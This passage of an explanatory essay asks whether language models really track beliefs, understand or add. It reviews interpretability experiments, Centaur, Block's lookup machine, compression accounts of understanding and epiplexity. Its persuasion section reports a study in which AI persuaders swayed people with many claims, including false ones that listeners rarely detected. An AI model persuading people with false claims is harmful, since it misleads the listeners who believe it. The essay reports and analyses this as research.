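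Because the story has only two drinks, a model might instead name the other one because the swap disrupted its calculation, though disruption probably wouldn't produce that answer so consistently. This explanation is also less likely because Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using stories with three characters and three drinks.

Another test changed the tags without changing the words. The researchers reversed the story's two sentences, so that coffee came first and beer second. They then copied the residual stream at each drink's name from the reversed story to the same word in the original. When they did this between layers 33 and 38, the model answered that Carla believed the cup contained beer, although her cup still contained coffee in the original text.

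They also swapped the tags on the names and objects. If the model copies these tags both to the drinks and to the question, a swap should change both copies, so they would still match and the answer would stay the same. As predicted, the swap had little effect. When the researchers kept the drinks' residual streams fixed, so that only the question's copy changed, the answer switched to the other drink.

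### When one character can see the other

In a second version, the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. The correct answer to what Bob believes is in the cup then changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model marks the sentence about who can see whom, then looks back at it while processing the question.

They tested this by copying residual stream activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. Between layers 10 and 23, copying the activations for the visibility sentence was enough to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, copying those for the question and answer tokens was enough. Between layers 24 and 31, both sets had to be copied. We would expect this if the model were matching a mark in the sentence with a copy of it in the question, since changing only one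 would break the match.

They are less sure what this lookback retrieves. It may retrieve Carla's tag, which would let the model find what she did, but they can't tell from stories with only two characters.

### What the stories leave out

Most of these experiments gave similar results in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The researchers chose all three models because they answered over 80% of questions correctly, both with and without the visibility sentences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 35% without those sentences and 9% with them. The experiments used only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so they explain only its correct answers.

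The stories come from four templates. The prompt states that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown", so the model didn't have to work out for itself how people form beliefs.

None of the three models reliably solved the version with visibility sentences when there were three characters. This seriously weakens the case for calling this belief tracking a capacity, because the rule is the same for three characters as for two.

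Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookbacks in BigToM, a set of more varied stories, but they couldn't repeat every test there. The tags were also in different parts of the residual stream than in the restaurant stories, so the model may use the same kind of procedure in both settings with different internal representations.

### Probes and steering

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to look for beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk, either while she watches or without her seeing. They trained one probe on each attention head to predict whether a statement such as "the pitcher contains oat milk" was true, and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

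The probes could predict what was true from many heads. They could not predict Noor's belief from most heads, but they were over 80% accurate for a group in the middle layers. This evidence is correlational, so the researchers also steered the model. They added numbers to the output of selected heads to push it in the direction that the probes associated with false statements that the character believes.

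| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, steered | DeepSeek-7B | DeepSeek-7B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief questions correct | 33% | 66% | 47% | 74% |
| True-belief questions correct | 95% | 85% | 73% | 63% |
| Both versions of a story correct | 31% | 58% | 37% | 38% |

Steering along random directions had almost no effect, which is evidence that these particular directions causally influence the answers. But the last row shows that only Mistral clearly improved at telling the two versions apart. Steering mostly made DeepSeek more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, much as longer reasoning did for o3-mini.

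A direction found using questions about beliefs also helped Mistral predict actions, raising its score on the false-belief versions from 30% to 40%. This suggests that Mistral's internal representations of the two kinds of question partly overlap.

### Damaging a few parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, searched for parameters that are especially important for false-belief tasks. They estimated how much changing each parameter would increase the loss on these tasks, and excluded parameters that mattered for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced the selected parameters with an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 of 8 billion, clearly lowered scores on the tasks, while random changes had no such effect.

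The log loss on Wikipedia text barely changed, which shows that a model can lose an ability with little effect on its average loss over ordinary text. However, the models also got worse at copying long sequences, and most did worse on a general knowledge test. The evidence is causal, but it doesn't show that any parameters are used only for reasoning about minds.

The damage mainly affected how the models use rotary position encoding, a common method of representing the relative positions of tokens. Wu and colleagues found no comparable set of parameters in a model without this encoding. A procedure that relies on order of appearance could well fail when information about position is disrupted, though neither they nor Prakash and colleagues tested that connection. In a release from Stevens Institute of Technology, one of the researchers said that models use patterns for tracking positions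 to form internal "beliefs". That claim goes beyond the experiment, because disrupting position would harm many abilities unrelated to beliefs.

### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

If a model tracks beliefs with a general-purpose mechanism, that mechanism should also handle texts that don't involve minds. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) first examined texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They used interchange interventions on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, training a small part of the residual stream to control the answer.

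They found two parts. One, which they call the value slot, holds a colour. A slot trained to control answers about Anna's belief had 87% to 95% as much effect on answers about the real cup, so the slot doesn't mark a colour as believed or real. The other, the router, is at the question and determines which of the two colours the model gives.

Researchers tested the router by copying it from a text about someone's belief about another object of a different colour. The model switched from giving the cup's real colour to giving the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the colour from the other text. As with the beer result, the copied numbers determined where the model looked for the answer but did not contain the answer itself.

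A probe could also identify with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the slot at that word did not control which colour the model produced. A researcher using only the probe might have looked for the distinction in the wrong place.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, compared beliefs with paintings, the past and hypothetical situations in three models of about 3 billion parameters. They trained a router on one kind of context and applied it to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random part of the residual stream and 1 is the router's effect in its own context, its average effect in the other contexts was 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89 for the three models. Belief was no more separate from hypotheticals than other kinds of context were. This is causal evidence that these models use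 much of the same machinery for what a character believes as for what a painting shows.

Researchers can sometimes train an intervention to produce the effect they want even if the model doesn't normally work that way. To check for this, Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from one model, OLMo-2-7B, during an ordinary run. The model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This problem doesn't affect Prakash and colleagues' main results, because they got the same answers when they copied the whole residual stream.

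*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for this kind of research, reports that some attention heads in the Pythia models handle personal beliefs and others handle beliefs attributed to someone else. Switching these heads off confirmed their roles, which is causal evidence. The heads developed alongside the corresponding abilities during pretraining, but that timing is only a correlation. These findings are consistent with shared machinery, since some heads could specialise in beliefs while using a general method of storing and retrieving values.

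Using general bookkeeping doesn't rule out theory of mind, since people also use ordinary memory to track what others believe. Belief is distinctive because it depends on what someone has seen or heard. Steele and colleagues tested whether models track this dependence without being given any rules. In their story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. When the story changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen and Mistral models with at least 7 billion parameters changed their answer about which colour she believed the cup was in about 99% of cases. These models had therefore learned from training that people believe what they see.

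But the text states whom Carol saw, so a model can pass by choosing that painter's colour. In the stories about Adu's flower, the reader has to infer what Adu can see, and none of these studies of model internals shows how a model would do that.

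## When an approximation is useful, and what it would need to count as the capacity

Someone who uses a language model to check a sum or draft a letter rarely needs to know whether it follows the rules of addition or keeps track of what the reader believes. An approximation is good enough if the cases it is used on resemble those it was fitted to, its errors do little harm or are easy to catch, and nothing better is available. Any of these conditions can stop holding even if the approximation doesn't change.

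### When the questions change

Suppose a model adds correctly unless both numbers have more than eight digits, in which case it always gets the answer wrong. If one training sum in a thousand is that long, the error rate over all of them is

0.999 × 0% + 0.001 × 100% = 0.1%

A test on new sums from the same source would also give about 0.1%. Now an accountant at a central bank starts using the model, and half of her sums are that long. Her error rate is

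0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 100% = 50%

Long sums are 500 times as common in her work as in the training text, so her error rate is 500 times as high. The same reasoning gives a general limit. If ti and ui are the shares of cases of type i in training and in use, and ei is the error rate on that type, then

error in use = Σ ui ei ≤ k × Σ ti ei

where k is the largest of the ratios ui/ti. The accountant is the worst case for k = 500. If the model made the same number of errors but spread them evenly over short and long sums, she would still see only 0.1%. For a type of case that never came up in training, k is infinite and the average error rate guarantees nothing.

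How much the errors matter depends on what they cost. Suppose a correct answer saves the accountant 10 minutes, and an error she doesn't notice costs her 5 hours. If e is the error rate, she gains on average only when

10(1 − e) − 300e > 0

so e must be below about 3.2%. But if she can check any answer in 2 minutes and redo the wrong ones herself, the condition becomes

8(1 − e) − 2e > 0

and she gains at any error rate below 80%. Programmers can profit from unreliable generated code for this reason, as long as they have good tests to run it against. The accountant also has a calculator, however, so she has no reason to use the model for sums at all.

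### Predicting what people will choose

Psychologists now have an approximation of human behaviour that they can use in this way. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They computed the log loss only on the tokens that recorded these choices, so Centaur learned to predict a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything that person had done so far.

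On participants left out of training, Centaur's log loss was equivalent to about 0.63 bits per choice, compared with 0.84 for the original Llama and 0.81 for the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also kept its lead when a familiar task involved magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a game with two options gained a third. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Researchers normally fit them to each participant separately, but Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for everyone.

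Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Under one candidate rule, people pick the product with more positive ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the rule did not. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority, so the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the change improved the score from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

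This use meets all the conditions for a helpful approximation. Centaur had trained on this kind of experiment, and the researchers could check its suggestions against real choices. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, too few to train a separate predictor. The procedure doesn't require Centaur to think like a person.

### Whether Centaur behaves like a person

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition and a step towards a unified theory of it. Critics object to this description more than to Centaur's predictions.

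Predicting a person's next choice can be much easier than behaving as people do. If a participant makes 100 choices and changes her mind once, a program that always predicts "the same as last time" will get 98 of the last 99 choices right. But if the program has to make all the choices itself, using its own previous choices as input, it will repeat its first choice every time.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur in this second way. In one task, the first option paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 rounds. Some runs of Centaur never switched. The original Llama was worse at predicting choices but switched more like the simulated learner that served as the standard. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

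Binz and colleagues had run a similar check on another game and found that Centaur earned about as much as people, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored its options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same game but looked at how behaviour changed with the number of rounds left. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. The two teams measured different features of play, so both results may be correct.

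In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

This conclusion goes further than the result. A participant's earlier choices show much about how she understood the task, so a predictor can manage without the instructions. The transcripts also showed people pressing keys other than J, so Centaur could predict better by ignoring the false instruction, and it had been trained only to predict. Centaur did significantly worse without the true instructions, so it had been using them. The experiment is better evidence that predicting someone who follows instructions is a different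 ability from following them.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. A news report quoted in the blog post *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025) gives two examples from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could be prompted to give reaction times of 1 millisecond. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue clock but works quite differently inside.

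Whether a system explains how people do something is a separate question from whether it can do it, though participants in the dispute tend to conflate the two. A digital clock and a mechanical clock both tell the time, but studying the digital one won't teach anyone how springs and gears keep time. Likewise, if Centaur works differently from people, it is a poor explanation of them. But a difference in mechanism doesn't show that a system lacks an ability, unless having the ability means exercising it as humans do.

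### Persuading people

Persuasion seems to depend more on understanding, since a good persuader apparently has to know what the listener thinks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in almost 19,000 conversations. Listeners rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text chat. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them, raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

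In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the difference in attitudes to the amount of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, so this figure is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the result of limiting the AI's messages.

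The effect is therefore real whether or not the system understands its listener, and a campaign or charity could use it without knowing whether it does. The effect is also weak evidence of understanding, because reading the other person closely seems to have added little for anyone in these short chats between strangers. Most of the human persuaders reported relying on stories, shared values or careful listening, and they did no better than those who relied on facts.

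The persuader and the listener also have different reasons to care about errors. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. False claims did the persuader almost no harm, so the approximation is useful to the charity but may not be to the person who believes it. The effects on attitudes mostly faded, however. Among people the researchers contacted five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

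### A machine that looks up its conversation

Some philosophers think that no amount of successful behaviour would be enough to count as the capacity. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His best-known example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length, say an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line.

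The machine gives a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, but it only searches a list, and the people who wrote the list did all the thinking. If that is right, two systems may differ in whether they are intelligent even if they would behave the same way in every situation.

A common objection is that nobody could build this machine. If the judge has ten sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation of 80 turns can go 10^80 ways, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't refute Block's argument, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to be correct for imaginary cases too.

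But the reply matters for real systems. If each line takes 60 bits to store, an 8-billion-parameter model, with room for about 29 billion bits, couldn't hold a list covering nine exchanges. If it can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up, it must compute most of its replies. Good behaviour over a wide enough range therefore rules out a complete list, but not a collection of shortcuts like those Llama 3 8B uses for arithmetic. So Block's example is a better argument for looking inside a system than for expecting a table there.

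### When a match is wide enough

On a behavioural view, a system that does the right thing in a wide enough range of cases has the capacity, however it works. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) cites Robert Brandom, who treats understanding as practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus, who holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. De Haan and colleagues took a similar approach to theory of mind.

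Functional views require more than correct answers, because they identify a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, what it leads to and how it combines with other states. A system that believes Anna hasn't seen her keys move should have an internal state that arises from her absence and affects its answers about where she will look, what she will say and whether she will be surprised. Block's machine has no such state, only separate conversations in which each answer happens to be right. A functionalist can therefore deny that the machine understands Anna while accepting that a computer might.

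Keller and Eisenmann describe a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can study an information-processing system by asking what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, or what physical parts carry out the procedure. A behavioural view requires only that two systems solve the same problem. A functional view usually also requires some similarity of procedure, and neither view requires similar parts.

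On the behavioural view, it is hard to say how wide a range of cases is wide enough. Every test is finite, and the accountant's model would pass a test of a thousand ordinary sums with about one error. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that people developed the concept of understanding to deal with this problem. Passengers can't watch a pilot land in every kind of weather, so they want to know whether she understands flying. If she does, she will probably cope with conditions nobody has tested. On this account, even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to look for understanding, because it helps predict behaviour in new cases.

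### What text leaves out

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning. They define form as the words themselves, and meaning as the relation between the words and the things outside language that a speaker uses them to convey.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the castaways. It can keep up small talk, but then the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it has no useful reply.

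As a prediction about behaviour, this has held up poorly. Chat systems answer questions of that kind, partly because their training text contains far more about bears than two castaways would write. Othello-GPT also shows that a network can recover the state of a board from a list of moves alone. So form can reveal much of the structure of what people write about.

Meaning involves more than structure, though. If someone swapped the words "left" and "right" in every text ever written, a model trained on the result would learn that most people write with their left hand and that the heart lies slightly to the right. Its writing would be consistent, but it couldn't work out from the text which side either word refers to. A model trained on ordinary text is in the same position, yet it can still give correct directions to a reader who knows the words.

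How much this matters depends on the ability. Addition consists almost entirely of relations between numbers, so a system that has captured them lacks little or nothing. Following a story about hidden objects also depends mostly on relations, between who was present and what moved, but recognising the colour red does not. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn from form alone, and many current models also train on images.

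In their 2025 Science article "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare these models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to treat the models mainly as intelligent agents. A market price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about goods, though the market itself has no understanding of them.

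Viewing language models as a cultural technology explains much of their usefulness. Someone who asks a model how to remove a wine stain benefits from what other people learned about stains, and the model needs no experience of its own. The view also gives a reason to expect problems on subjects few people have written about. But a pocket calculator is also a technology, and it really does add, so calling a model a cultural technology describes where its information came from without settling which procedures it has built from that information.

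### Kepler and the stenographer

In Queloz and Beckmann's account, a system understands a domain if it has an internal model of how things in that domain are related, and this model helps it predict and compress data about them. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding, meaning that understanding produces compression but isn't identical with it.

The main example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions, from which Kepler worked out his laws. These laws compress the catalogue, since a few numbers for each planet are enough to calculate roughly where it will be. A stenographer could also compress the catalogue by writing it in shorthand, without learning anything about the planets.

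Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 entries, each with 100 bits of repetitive wording and 30 bits for a measured position. Shorthand cuts the wording to 10 bits per entry. Kepler's laws don't shorten the wording, but they predict each position so well that only 10 bits of correction are needed. Stating either the shorthand or the laws takes another 5,000 bits.

| Version | Wording | Positions | Shorthand or laws | Total bits |
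|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 1,300,000 |
| Shorthand | 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 | 405,000 |
| Kepler's laws | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,105,000 |

The stenographer saves over four times as many bits as Kepler, so the amount of compression can't measure how well either understands the heavens. Queloz and Beckmann accept this. They call compression "promiscuous" because one can compress the same data by grasping very different structures. In their view, compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure, and what a system understands depends on which structure that is, so the stenographer has grasped something about the notation while Kepler has grasped something about the planets.

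This gives the right answer only once we have decided which bits are about the planets. That is easy for the table but hard for a web page, where a single word may depend on grammar, style and fact at once. One way to tell is to vary the notation and the subject separately. If someone records Venus in different coordinates, Kepler's laws still help, but the shorthand may be useless. For a list of ships written in the same style, only the shorthand helps. Similarly, we can test a language model by keeping a problem the same and changing its wording or setting, as Muchovej and colleagues did when they moved a puzzle about fruit to a film festival.

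Structure in the text itself can be deep. Queloz and Beckmann point out that when a model captures English grammar, it captures something much deeper than which words tend to occur together, even though grammar is still a fact about language.

The claim that compression always reflects structure holds only if we count the program's length as part of the compressed size, as Queloz and Beckmann do. Otherwise, a program that contains the whole catalogue could reproduce it from a single bit without capturing any pattern. Counting the program's length also gives them a reason to exclude Block's machine, whose list is vastly longer than any conversation it could be used to compress. Large language models pass this test easily, since they save far more bits on their training text than their parameters take up. They must have captured a great deal of structure, though the number of bits saved doesn't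 show whether that structure belongs to the language or to the world.

Zip files are a harder case for the account. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a zip program does register real patterns in how strings recur, and so is sensitive to structure in a modest sense. Many readers will feel that this sets the bar for understanding too low. The reply is less of a problem if we always specify what the system is supposed to understand, since nobody would rely on a zip program to answer questions about a file's contents.

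Queloz and Beckmann's account also explains why people are so quick to credit chatbots with understanding. People need to demonstrate and teach what they know, which pushes human understanding towards a few principles they can state. Being able to explain those principles is therefore a quick and fairly reliable sign that a person understands. Training a network for prediction creates no such pressure, so the network may end up with what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which is accurate but too complicated to explain. A language model can also learn the explanations separately, from human writing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the school method of addition while using a different one.

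### What to measure

Perfection can't be the standard, because people's abilities are approximate too, and a criterion that people fail can't be used to distinguish them from a model. The participants in Trott and colleagues' comparison got only 82.7% of the false-belief passages right, and most adults make mistakes when they add long columns of figures.

Four kinds of evidence are more useful than an average score, and the first is range. A tester should define the class of cases in advance and report accuracy for each type, such as sums with different numbers of digits and carries. Accuracy may fall as sums get longer, as it does for people doing mental arithmetic. But if it drops sharply just beyond the lengths common in training, the system has probably learned something narrower than addition.

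Block's machine would pass a test of range alone, so testers also need to see how a system responds to interventions. Changing a detail that matters, such as whether a character can see into a bag, should change the answer, and changing an irrelevant detail should not. Testers with access to the internals can also alter a state and check that every answer depending on it changes accordingly. For example, altering a state that represents what Carla saw should affect every answer about what she believes, whereas deleting a conversation from Block's machine would affect only that conversation.

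Related judgements should also agree. Someone who can add should know that if 47 + 38 is 85, then 85 − 38 is 47. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums and 90% of the matching subtractions right. It would get both right on about 81% of the pairs if it used two unrelated methods, and closer to 90% if it used one method that always failed on the same numbers. Random slips can lower the figure even for a single method, so testers should repeat each question and see whether the same pairs keep failing. Centaur shows this kind of mismatch, since its predictions are accurate but its play is not lifelike.

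Finally, Queloz and Beckmann propose that the mistakes of someone who understands a domain follow a pattern that reflects the limits of her model of it, while a system without understanding fails erratically. Shortcuts also produce patterns, so the proposal needs to specify what the errors should depend on. A child who forgets to carry gets nearly every sum with a carry wrong, and her errors depend on a feature of addition. GPT-4's errors on ciphers depended partly on how likely the hidden sentence was, which has nothing to do with the cipher. People show some of this weakness too, since they accept bad arguments more readily when they already believe the conclusion. They can often overcome it by taking time to work through the problem on paper, so it is worth testing whether a model's errors also shrink when it can write out intermediate steps.

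The approximation's usefulness also depends on the pattern of its errors. If the accountant knows that the model fails only on sums with more than eight digits, she can do those on her calculator and trust the rest. If its errors depend on whether the right answer looks familiar, she can't tell which sums to check until she has worked them out herself.

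## What a learner with limited computation can extract from text

Developers fit a language model to text that people wrote, which suggests a limit on what it can do. If the model is a compressed copy of its training text, it seems that it can't contain anything the text lacks, or be more capable than the people who wrote the text, just as a JPEG never shows more of a scene than the photograph it came from.

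### Information for an unlimited observer

Information theory appears to confirm this. Let W be some fact about the world, X a body of text, and Y anything that a computer produces from X alone, such as a trained model's parameters. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

so the parameters can't reveal more about W than the text does. Kolmogorov complexity follows a similar rule, since running a program on a text can add at most about the length of the program.

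Both results are correct, but they treat a text as containing everything that an observer with unlimited computation could work out from it. By this measure, anyone who has the number 8,633 has all the information about its prime factors, 89 and 97. The same is true of a 600-digit product of two large primes, although no known method could find its factors on today's computers in a human lifetime. Someone who has that product and is then told its factors would therefore gain no information.

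Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, first published in January 2026, that such results mislead people about machine learning because real learners have limited computation. They describe three apparent paradoxes. Each is a statement that holds for an unlimited observer but conflicts with what happens in practice:

- Processing cannot add information. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from games against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, while the trained network has tens of millions of parameters.
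- The order of the data does not matter, because learning X and then Y provides as much information as learning Y and then X. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left.
- Maximising likelihood, which is the same as lowering the log loss, only matches the distribution that the data came from. A simple process should therefore need only a simple model. Yet simple rules can produce patterns that take a lot of learning to predict.

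### Separating structure from randomness

Their solution is to limit the two-part code to programs that finish in time. Let X be a dataset and T the largest number of steps allowed. Among all the programs P that can generate such data and compute its probability within T steps, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[−log2 P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average length of the encoded data. If P* is the best such program, then

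epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[−log2 P*(X)]

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that a learner with a given time limit can usefully extract from the data. Time-bounded entropy is the amount of information in the data that still looks random to that learner.

A million fair coin flips have a million bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, since the best program just gives each result a probability of one half. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very little of either. A pseudorandom generator, a short program for producing random-looking digits, can turn a secret 128-bit key into a million digits. An observer with unlimited computation would find at most 128 bits of entropy in them. But if the generator is as secure as cryptographers assume good ones are, an observer who can't try all the keys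 will find nearly a million bits, because for that observer the computation has added randomness but no structure.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. Their simpler method uses prequential coding. If pi is the network just before it trains on item zi, then

epiplexity ≈ Σ [log2 p_final(zi) − log2 pi(zi)]

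This is the area between the loss curve and its final level, which was 2 million bits in the earlier example of prequential coding. The area is almost zero for random data because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data because the loss falls almost at once.

This estimate subtracts one upper limit from another, so it may be too high or too low. It also doesn't guarantee that a program of that length would run within the time limit. A stricter method trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to guide it. This takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives a figure several times lower, although the two methods mostly rank similar datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that both methods take too much computation to use directly as a training signal.

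One can also apply the simpler method to published trends in loss. Suppose the part of the loss that more data can remove falls as (D0/D)^β, where D is the number of training tokens and D0 and β are constants. The area is then

β/(1 − β) × D0^β × D^(1−β)

With the constants that Finzi and colleagues use, the estimate for a trillion tokens of text is about 90 billion bits of structure and about 2.7 trillion bits of randomness. For a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images, the estimate is only about 5 billion bits of structure. These figures assume that the trends hold for networks of any size, and the method tends to overestimate. Still, they suggest that structure makes up only a few per cent of the information in text.

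### Rules that take 8 bits to state

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes and takes 8 bits to state. Finzi and colleagues gave networks a starting row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They compared three rules:

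| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Soon reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | Did not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

To an observer with unlimited computation, the three rules are equally simple, and the final row contains no information beyond the starting row and the rule. But the networks could learn far more from rule 54 than from the other two. So processing can produce data that gives a limited learner more to learn. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies this to physics, where running a simulation makes implicit structure accessible to such a learner.

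### Gliders in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life uses a two-dimensional grid in which each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step.

Three live cells form a horizontal row on an otherwise empty grid. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The empty cells directly above and below the middle each have three live neighbours and become alive. The row has become a column, and the next step turns it back into a row.

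Another pattern, the glider, has five live cells and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Suppose a glider starts near a corner of an otherwise empty grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and we want to know where it will be after 400 steps. A program that updates every cell at every step makes 400 million updates. Someone who knows how gliders move can divide 400 by 4 and move the pattern 100 cells along the diagonal.

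The rule of the Game of Life contains nothing about gliders. But to predict a crowded board, an observer who can't simulate every step would have to recognise many kinds of object and know how fast they move and what happens when they collide. A program containing this knowledge would be much longer than the rule but would need far less computation. An observer with enough time to apply the rule at every step doesn't need that program. The same boards can therefore have higher epiplexity for the more limited observer, who needs knowledge that isn't in the process that generated them.

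Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on this difference. Two observers, one with much less computation than the other, need about the same amount of structure to predict one step. To predict many steps, the more limited observer needs more structure, and the gap grows without limit as the board gets larger. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

The researchers do have experimental evidence from rule 54. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out the row after every four steps. With little computation, the direct method gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose at first as the computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step method gave the shorter description and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had found the short rule. The researchers inferred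 this explanation from the description lengths and did not examine how the networks worked. They expect such drops to be rare for natural data, because simulating the physics behind it would take far too much computation.

### Chess games in two orders

The order of the data matters to a learner with limited computation because some calculations, such as multiplying two primes, are much easier to do than to reverse. Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of order on chess games from the website Lichess, using networks with up to 160 million parameters. They put each game's moves before its final position in one version of the data and after it in the other.

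A network that reads the final position first has to work out which moves might have led to it, which is harder than following the moves to the position. With enough computation, the position-first order gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With a small compute budget there was no difference, probably because the networks had learned only simple patterns common to both orders.

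The researchers then trained networks from each group further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. Those that had learned from the position-first order were clearly better at judging which player was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. This fits their warning that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular new task, since it measures how much structure is learned, regardless of what that structure is about. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity measures the structure available in principle, not how learning extracts it.

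Finzi and colleagues also use epiplexity to explain why training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than training on images does. When they compared web text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity, and over 99% of the information in the images was random. The explanation is plausible, but these kinds of data differ in many other ways that could also affect how well learning transfers.

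### Predicting what the writer did not have to work out

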